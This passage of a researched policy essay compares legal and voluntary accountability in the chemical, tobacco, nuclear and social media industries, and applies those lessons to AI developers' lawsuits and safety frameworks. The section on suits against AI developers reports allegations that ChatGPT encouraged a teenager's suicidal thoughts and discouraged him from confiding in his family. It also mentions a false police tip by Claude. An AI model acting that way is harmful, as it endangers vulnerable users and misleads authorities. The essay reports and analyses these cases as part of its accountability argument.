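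3M's files became public through a separate case, which Minnesota brought in 2010 over polluted groundwater. 3M settled for $850 million in February 2018, on the day the trial was due to begin, and the state's attorney general then published a large collection of the company's internal documents. In one, a scientist resigning in 1999 called PFOS "the most insidious pollutant since PCB", a group of industrial chemicals that the United States had banned twenty years earlier. In 2023, 3M agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion, without admitting liability.

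### Meta in court

A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. People suing social media companies therefore targeted product design, such as videos that play automatically, rather than particular posts. In the first such case to reach a verdict, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube had been a substantial factor in her harm, and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and both companies appealed in July. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, had settled before the trial for undisclosed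 sums.

The same week, a New Mexico jury reached a much larger figure, calculated differently, in a case where the state accused Meta of misleading young people about the risks of its platforms. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 used the platform because Meta had not properly informed them, or would not have used it if Meta had. They estimated 75,000, fewer than half of the roughly 180,000 teenagers in the state who used Instagram in an average month. At the maximum penalty of $5,000 each, the total was $375 million.

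The judge then heard a second phase of the case without a jury to decide whether the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably harms the community's health or safety. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* points out that the total of $942 million was a small fraction of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion.

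His findings quote internal Meta documents. In 2019, staff tested which accounts Instagram recommended to adults who behaved like "groomers" (people who befriend children to abuse them) and found that 26% belonged to teenagers. A presentation from May 2020 used arrows to link fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time spent. Another, from August 2022, estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

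New Mexico's third judgment against Meta concerned the company's public statements and did not involve children. The case followed the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's use of data from about 87 million Facebook profiles to target political advertisements in 2016. In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully lied on 26 occasions about privacy, hate speech and related matters, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Jurors accepted the state's argument that a false public statement could deceive all 2.1 million residents, whether or not they used Facebook, and so counted more than 43 million violations. On 21 October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, or about $580 per violation.

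The $25 billion figure may well be reduced or overturned. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion and was expected to appeal. Meta's lawyers objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican heard the statements or was harmed by them.

| Case against Meta | Date | Amount | Basis | Latest known position |
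|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley, Los Angeles | March 2026 | $6 million, jointly with YouTube | Negligent design harmed one user | Both companies appealed in July |
| New Mexico, child safety | March and August 2026 | $942 million | Misleading young users; public nuisance | Judgment of 6 August |
| 47 states, child safety | August 2026 | $12.2 to $17.1 billion | Settlement during trial | Court approved it on 26 August |
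| New Mexico, privacy | October 2026 | $25 billion | Deceiving the state's residents | Appeal expected |

### The settlement with 47 states

The largest child-safety case came to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Four states claimed, as dozens of others had, that Meta had designed its platforms to hook children, hidden the dangers and illegally collected data from under-13s. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break, and accused him of promoting it in public when very few teenagers used it. The two sides settled the next day, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement within hours.

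Meta will pay the settlement over ten years. Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) puts the total between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, depending on what Meta's rivals do. Meta put it at about $18 billion, and said about $5.3 billion of this would go to the states only if YouTube and TikTok also paid and adopted a one-hour daily limit for teenagers, a night-time block and stronger age checks. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that the two companies would split a sum equal to Meta's, while Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*, says they would have to pay about $5.3 billion each.

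The clause serves much the same purpose as the protection the cigarette companies obtained in 1998 against rivals that had not signed the settlement. A platform that sends teenagers away after two hours risks losing them to one that doesn't. Meta (2026) argued that the measures would be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too, which is probably true and also in Meta's interest. If they do, Meta's own limit falls from two hours to one.

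Meta also agreed to hide "like" counts from teenagers, offer them a feed that does not use an algorithm to hold their attention, and block notifications during school hours. News From The States reports that New Mexico's judge had repeatedly cited Section 230 and constitutional protection for free speech as reasons he could not make Meta change its algorithm. A company can agree in a settlement to changes that a court or legislature might have no power to impose.

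The independent auditor may be the most useful settlement term for learning what Meta knows. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", report regularly and be free to take concerns to the states. The auditor will assess both whether Meta has installed the new features and whether they work. But neither California's announcement nor Minnesota's mentions a public archive like the one the tobacco settlements created, so the public may learn only what the auditor and the states choose to publish.

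The settlement also left some questions unanswered. Meta denies the allegations, and the attorneys general did not announce any admission that its products had injured children. Mark Zuckerberg, who had been due to testify, no longer had to. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the money was "hardly a body blow". Even the maximum payment averages about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

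### Did social media cause the harm?

The verdicts settle less about this than their size suggests. The Los Angeles jury decided only what had harmed one woman. The New Mexico jury based its $375 million award on the number of young people Meta had misled, and did not have to decide whether any of them had become ill.

The New Mexico judge went further and found that problematic social media use is a cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. He relied partly on a 2023 warning by the US Surgeon General and on doctors who said they were seeing more addicted patients. He also cited worsening trends, including a 31% rise in the adolescent suicide rate between 2009–2013 and 2019–2023. Such trends alone don't establish the cause. The judge acknowledged that mental health depends on many things, and quoted a US National Academies report that lists violence, poverty, isolation and other proposed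 explanations.

Researchers disagree along similar lines. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reported in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Others, including Jean Twenge, a psychologist who testified for New Mexico, replied that averaging over all teenagers and all screens hides a stronger link between heavy social media use and depression in girls. Experiments offer better evidence of cause, but most have been short and many have studied adults. In one published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being.

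Discovery turned up a similar experiment by Meta. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, the company found in 2020 that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. It ended the project and did not publish the results. Meta said the method was flawed, and it may have been, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and might have expected to feel better. But outside researchers could have judged the study for themselves if Meta had published it.

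In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta could not use legal privilege to withhold some communications in which its lawyers had advised employees about research on harm to teenagers. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Gonzalez Rogers also raised concerns about the company's handling of privilege at the hearing where she approved the settlement.

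### Where lawsuits fall short

Lawsuits take a long time to start and to finish. DuPont's chief of toxicology wrote about the rats' livers in 1961, and Bilott read about PFOA nearly 40 years later. The social media cases have moved faster, but many of the teenagers who used Instagram when the states began investigating it in 2021 are now adults.

Someone also has to be injured, know it and be able to prove the cause. Courts generally require proof that the defendant's product more likely than not caused this particular person's illness. Take the earlier example of second-hand smoke, in which exposure raises the number of people with heart disease from 100 in every 1,000 to 130. The smoke caused 30 of the 130 cases, so the chance that it caused any one of them is:

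30 ÷ 130 ≈ 23%

Each of the 130 people could lose in court, even though everyone agreed that the smoke had made 30 of them ill. States have been effective plaintiffs partly because they can sue over the overall cost of a product, or over deception, without proving what made each person ill.

Confidential settlements can prevent later victims from seeing the evidence an earlier victim uncovered. Suppose a product injures 100 people, each with a claim worth $1 million. Victims win 60% of the time if they have the company's internal documents and 10% of the time if they don't. If the first victim's documents become public, the company can expect to pay the other 99 about $59 million. If the documents stay secret, it can expect to pay them about $10 million. The company would therefore gain by paying the first victim up to $49 million extra for silence. The first victim would have a strong financial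 reason to accept, and the other 99 could expect to receive far less compensation.

In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum modelled how confidential settlements affect product safety. In their model, a firm able to settle confidentially sells less safe products on average than one committed to openness, because it has less to lose from a defect. Customers who realise this may buy less, so some firms would do better to commit to openness, provided an auditor could verify cheaply enough that they were complying. Secrecy can also benefit victims. A family may not want strangers to read about a child's illness, and a company might offer less money, or fight longer, if it could not buy confidentiality. Courts could protect a family's privacy and still publish the company's own research, as the tobacco settlements did.

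Social media companies have settled several cases before the evidence could come out at trial. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta settled in May with a school district whose case would have been the first of its kind to reach a jury.

### Suits against AI developers

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, and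 there was no trial at which internal documents could become public.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026). A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims must then share what is left with its other creditors. Investors once valued Character.AI at more than $1 billion, but the winning bid for its platform at auction was just over $32 million. The company announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), before the court had approved the sale. It said users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. That protects children's privacy, but it could also make evidence unavailable unless the court orders someone to keep it.

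The best-known case against OpenAI began in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that Adam had shown signs of serious risk for years and had bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had suggested more than 100 times that he seek help. A court would have to decide whether Adam would have lived without the chatbot, a question as difficult as any about Instagram.

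By June 2026, OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). That month Florida became the first state to sue the company. In an 83-page complaint, the state alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots. The law covers what other people post, whereas a chatbot's replies come from the company's own product.

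Discovery in the injury cases has so far revealed little publicly about what AI developers knew. The Raines found their main evidence on their son's phone, in thousands of pages of conversations. Such records give AI plaintiffs an advantage that Kaley lacked, because they show the exact wording and timing of the product's messages to the user. They do not show what tests the developer ran before release or who decided that the results were good enough.

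Lawsuits about money and copyright have revealed more. Authors who sued Anthropic established that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. In Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified about a 52-page memo in which he had accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. In a case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. These would be very valuable to researchers who study the effects of chatbots, but the publishers' lawyers may use them only for the case.

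### Damages for a disaster

Liability works reasonably well in these cases because there is a known victim, a record of what happened and usually a company with enough money to pay. It would work much less well for a rare catastrophe, such as an epidemic that someone started with a model's help. Investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used, and even if they did, its developer would argue that the attacker was to blame.

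The size of the damage creates a further problem, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average harm is $1 billion a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But if the developer is worth $100 billion, it cannot lose more than that, and its own expected loss is only:

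0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

A developer that cared only about liability would not spend more than $100 million on prevention, even if the courts worked perfectly. Real developers have other reasons for caution, including their staff's wish to stay alive.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When a model causes a small harm that its developer can afford to compensate, but in a way that could easily have led to a disaster, he would let courts add punitive damages for the risk of that disaster, so that developers pay for it while they still can. The proposal usefully relies on accidents that have already occurred, but a judge would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and the US Supreme Court has generally disapproved of punitive damages more than nine times the compensation. The proposal would also miss dangerous incidents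 that injure nobody, such as Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, who had marked it as spam and so had little to sue for.

Governments could instead require developers to insure against disasters, as the United States has required of nuclear power plants since 1957. An insurer with billions at stake would want to see a model's safety tests before its release, whereas a plaintiff's lawyer sees them only after someone has been hurt. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to base them on. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

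## Voluntary codes and safety commitments

Lawsuits and insurance pressure a firm from outside by putting a price on harm. An industry can also write its own code, which competing firms agree to follow although no law requires them to.

Firms may write a code to persuade lawmakers that a law is unnecessary. They may also want to protect their shared reputation, since one firm's failings can put customers off the others, or to stop rivals from undercutting careful firms by skipping a costly precaution. In a study of American trade associations, Jennifer Nash found environmental codes only in industries that people saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

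After the Surgeon General's report on smoking in January 1964, the Federal Trade Commission proposed compulsory health warnings in cigarette advertisements. That April, to avoid a law, the cigarette companies adopted an advertising code that banned health claims and appeals to people under 21. They hired a former governor of New Jersey to enforce it and let him fine a company up to $100,000, but he appears never to have fined one. Two large manufacturers left within a few years, and the code fell out of use.

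### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little by itself to regain their good opinion.

Canadian chemical manufacturers started a programme called Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in October 1989. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

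American members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for how much pollution to cut. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not expelled any for poor performance, and competition law limited its power to punish them.

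King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories have had to file since 1987, under a law passed after Bhopal. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies up to 1996, and 130 to 160 of the companies were members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the estimated norm for a plant of its size and type.

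Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. Membership did not make them clean up faster. Other things being equal, non-members increased their yearly cut in emissions by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members increased theirs by only about two.

One of the analyses found that members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That method is stricter, but it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed their improvement.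 Emissions from the whole industry still fell by nearly half.

A heavily polluting company can benefit from joining a voluntary code without cleaning up. Suppose new equipment costs $10 million and improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $30 million to all the companies together. A company with 40% of the industry's sales gains $12 million, so it buys the equipment even if nobody else does. A company with 1% gains only $300,000, so it doesn't, but it still wants to join because membership is cheap and the public can't tell it apart from the larger company. The more it pollutes, the more it gains from looking like everyone else, which economists call adverse selection. King and Lenox add that membership works as a kind of insurance, since after an accident a company can say that it was following accepted practice.

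The industry later made Responsible Care stricter. In a reply to the study quoted by the Duke Chronicle (2002), it said it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report gave the study some of the credit for improving Responsible Care.

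### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Its teams include staff from other companies' plants, who know where to look for problems. James Ellis, who led INPO from 2005 to 2012, attributes its success partly to tough language, numerical grades and pressure from the rest of the industry.

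Some members resisted INPO at first. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO faced challenges during its first five years, after which the industry gave it more authority. If managers don't fix a problem, INPO can take it to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to executives being replaced or a plant being shut down. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which may make staff more candid but prevents the public from checking them.

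The companies also have money at stake in each other's safety. Under American law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. INPO's grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance. Devanney, a blogger and fierce critic of the government regulator, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

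The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine operators and close plants. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) found that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had no legal authority and that the commission did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But INPO could tell the commission about an uncooperative member. King and Lenox report that it had done so twice and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one case.

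Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged INPO a surprising success, and the United States has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since INPO began. It is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves, because the government also tightened its own rules after that accident and there were no non-members to compare. INPO also had an easier task than most trade associations, since many of its members were regional monopolies that lost no customers by sharing what they knew. Its task may be getting harder, as Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join.

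### When a code changes behaviour

These cases suggest that a code is most likely to work under four conditions:

- Its promises are measurable, so that people can tell whether a firm has kept them.
- Someone other than the firm checks.
- A firm that breaks a promise pays for it.
- One firm's failure is costly for the others, so they have a reason to police each other.

INPO met all four conditions. Responsible Care in the 1990s met only the last, and weakly, because each firm bore a small share of the damage to the industry's reputation. The cigarette code included a penalty, but it had little effect because nobody used it.

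### What AI developers promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks by February 2025. They also promised to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 12 companies had published a policy as of December 2025, so eight of the 20 still had not done so ten months after the deadline.

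The three leading developers have revised their frameworks several times since then, in both directions.

| Developer and date | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March and May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No limit of "medium" risk for release; persuasion no longer tracked | Clearer risk categories; reports on safeguards |
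| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | | New threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Anthropic, February to July 2026 | No general promise to pause | Regular risk reports; more outside review |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | | Earlier tracking of some risks; stronger security against misuse |

Anthropic made the most disputed change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if a model was about to reach a new level of capability and the required safeguards were not ready. Its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive also cited competition, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone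 without regulation.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise worthless. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not weaken any safeguards already in place. Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but it applied just as much in 2023, when the company made the promise. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before it had become difficult to keep.

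In the current version, from July 2026, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months and protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as those it has now. It treats many of the more demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It still promises to delay a model powerful enough to automate AI research until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If all its competitors can make that case for their own models, Anthropic promises to match their precautions.

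OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. The Decoder reports that since April 2025 the company has been able to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided this does not increase the overall risk. Fortune (2025) found experts divided over that year's revision. The revision removed the "medium" limit, but this was less drastic than it sounds, because the limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still requires safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

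OpenAI had to apply that last rule in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its then-unreleased model Astra and slowed its development, as the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of one type on hold. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September that the model had reached the threshold, and OpenAI has since released it.

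This is the best evidence so far that a framework can change what a developer does, since no company gives up computing power and weeks of training lightly. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold and which safeguards were enough, and it announced that it was rewriting the framework just as the strictest part came into use. The *Financial Times* had also reported that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

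Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly made its framework stricter. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the company now starts assessing and reducing some risks before they reach its critical thresholds, and has raised its security standard to cover insiders and well-funded criminals. Its record on publishing results is weaker. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which it denied.

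The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got above a D for its plans to control far more capable systems. xAI and Meta had also signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks, but their overall grades were around a D. As with Responsible Care, outsiders learned little about a company's safety from knowing it had joined.

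### How the frameworks compare with INPO

Some of the promises have become harder to measure. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and Anthropic (2026) lists its own failures to comply, including a set of tests finished three days late. The company then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests were worse. The current policy often asks for a "strong argument" that a risk is low. This standard may well suit a fast-changing technology better, but a breach of it is harder to identify than a missed deadline.

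Outside checks on AI companies' safety commitments are growing. Anthropic has promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, and the trust that helps oversee the company can order an outside review of a risk report. Otherwise, Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information. By contrast, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects every US nuclear plant, whether or not the operator thinks it has a problem.

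Neither the frameworks nor the Seoul commitments include a penalty, and a developer can change its framework whenever its leadership agrees. Some governments have begun to make frameworks compulsory, which could give them regulatory backing similar to INPO's.

AI developers bear some of the consequences of each other's failures. Only a few are at the frontier, and a disaster at one would probably bring new rules for all. But developers don't have to pay for each other's accidents, and unlike the nuclear companies, they compete for the same customers, so one may gain when a rival has to withdraw a model.

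Competition also makes conditional promises hard to use. Suppose three developers each promise to wait if the other two do. All three might be willing, yet each would carry on because it couldn't see whether the others were waiting. An inspector with access to all three could solve this.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He suggested basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that models divide text into pieces of different sizes. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 16, its perplexity for that word is 16. If it reads the same word as two pieces and gives each a probability of 1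 in 4, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the word equally well. Anthropic's models use more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so the two companies' scores are not comparable. Measuring per letter would largely fix this, but the developers would still have to agree on the text, the limit and who measures.

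## Laws that require firms to disclose hazards

Unlike a law, an AI developer's safety framework can change whenever its leadership agrees. Governments have required firms to report hazards for decades, with very uneven results. DuPont had a legal duty to tell the EPA about the dangers of PFOA but, according to the EPA, withheld important findings for about twenty years. How well such a law works depends on what triggers the duty to report, who receives the report and how soon, who checks it, and the penalty for not reporting.

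### What factories release

In 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturing plants that used more than a set amount of any of about 300 toxic chemicals had to report each year how much they had released into the air, water and ground. The EPA had to publish the reports in a database that anyone could search. The law did not limit the releases, but its supporters hoped that neighbours, journalists and investors would learn which plants were the worst polluters and press them to clean up.

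Some companies reacted quickly. In 1988, before the public had seen any figures, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years. The EPA released the first reports in June 1989. The economist James Hamilton later found that the listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, which suggests that even investors had not known how much the companies polluted.

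Reported releases then fell from nearly 5 billion pounds at more than 22,000 plants in 1988 (*Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*) to 3.3 billion pounds in 2022 (EPA, 2024). These totals understate the decline because the EPA added hundreds of chemicals and several industries, including metal mines and power stations, between those years. Among the chemicals and industries covered from the start, reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

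It is much less clear how much of this the law caused. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and an international treaty was forcing factories to give up several solvents that damaged the ozone layer. Power companies drove the more recent fall in air releases, probably because many of them burned less coal. Every large plant in the country had to report, so researchers had no similar plants that didn't report to compare them with.

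Some of the reported reductions in releases were also not real. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a 1998 study by Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller found that some of the largest reported cuts came from changes in how plants estimated or classified their waste. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show the reductions companies reported.

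Drinking water rules offer a cleaner test of disclosure. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to tell customers each year which contaminants they found, but only the larger ones must mail the report to every household. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that mailing the reports cut violations of water standards by 30% to 44%. Publicity can evidently change behaviour, though nobody can say how much of the fall in toxic releases it explains.

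The inventory also has an unusually good rule for who must report. A plant's duty to report depends on its use of a listed chemical, which an inspector can confirm from purchase records. The plant can't escape that duty by declining to test for hazards, as firms sometimes can when a law requires them to publish whatever their tests find. But the inventory covers only chemicals that the government already suspects are harmful, and PFOA, for example, was not listed until 2020.

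### Risks that only the firm knows about

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress passed in 1976, was meant to cover unsuspected hazards. A company must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one of its chemicals poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The company itself decides whether the information is serious enough to report, and the EPA has no routine way to learn of studies that companies don't submit.

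In 1981 DuPont found that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker at its West Virginia plant to her fetus. A few years later, it found the compound in the drinking water of nearby communities. It did not report either finding under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA learned of them mainly because Robert Bilott, a lawyer representing a farmer against DuPont, sent the agency documents from the lawsuit in 2001.

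The EPA brought its case against DuPont in 2004 and settled the following year. DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects (EPA, 2005), but did not admit liability. WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical* reports that seven of the eight counts concerned section 8(e), and that some rested on information the EPA obtained only after it brought the case. By the time of the settlement, researchers had found PFOA in the blood of 95% of the Americans they tested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

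An EPA official said the penalty sent "a strong message", and it was the largest administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained under an environmental law. It was small beside the product's earnings. Nathaniel Rich, writing in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2016, put DuPont's profit from products made with PFOA at $1 billion a year. On that figure the whole settlement cost:

$16.5 million ÷ $1 billion × 365 ≈ 6 days of profit

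Even if the true profit was only a tenth as large, the settlement cost about two months of it. If reporting the findings in 1981 would have cost DuPont just 1% of that lower profit each year, the total over 20 years would have been $20 million, which is more than the settlement. Staying silent would then have been cheaper even if DuPont had been certain that the EPA would catch it. The EPA could in theory have asked for far more, since the law allowed about $25,000 for each day of each violation. The lawsuits that followed cost DuPont much more than the penalty.

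Companies other than DuPont also failed to report on time. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap the fines of companies that handed over studies they should already have sent, and it received more than 10,000. Some companies may have been late in good faith, because "substantial risk" is a vague standard and many had presumably read it narrowly. But a duty that leaves so much to the firm's judgement needs either a clearer definition of what to report or someone who can inspect the firm's files.

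### Drug trials that nobody published

Drug companies seeking approval must send their trial results to the FDA, so the regulator usually sees far more than the EPA did. For a long time, doctors saw less than the FDA because they relied on medical journals, and companies could choose which trials to submit for publication.

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and his colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published about them. The trials covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. Of the 38 trials the FDA judged positive, 37 were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective, and only three were reported as the FDA had judged them.

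A doctor who read every published article would have seen 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive:

48 ÷ 51 = 94%

The true share was 38 of 74 trials, or 51%. The drugs' average benefit also looked about a third larger in the published articles than in the FDA's data. The drugs still beat placebo overall, but doctors were weighing the side effects against an exaggerated benefit. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

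A law passed in 2007 made companies and universities register most trials of drugs and medical devices soon after they began. If a product was on the market, they generally had to post its trial results on a public website within a year of collecting the main data. Registration matters as much as results because it lets outsiders see that a trial took place and notice when no results follow. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day for late sponsors.

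In 2020, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported that 41% of 4,209 trials with results due had posted them by the deadline. Another 23% had posted them late, and more than a third had not posted any. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, which have less reason to hide results but often have nobody assigned to report them. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed, and had not fined anyone by then.

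Even so, reporting has improved. In 2022 Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found that journals had accurately reported seven of the 15 unsuccessful ones, compared with about one in nine before. The law probably contributed, although leading medical journals had also announced in 2004 that they would refuse to publish trials that were not registered at the start.

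### Letting researchers into the data

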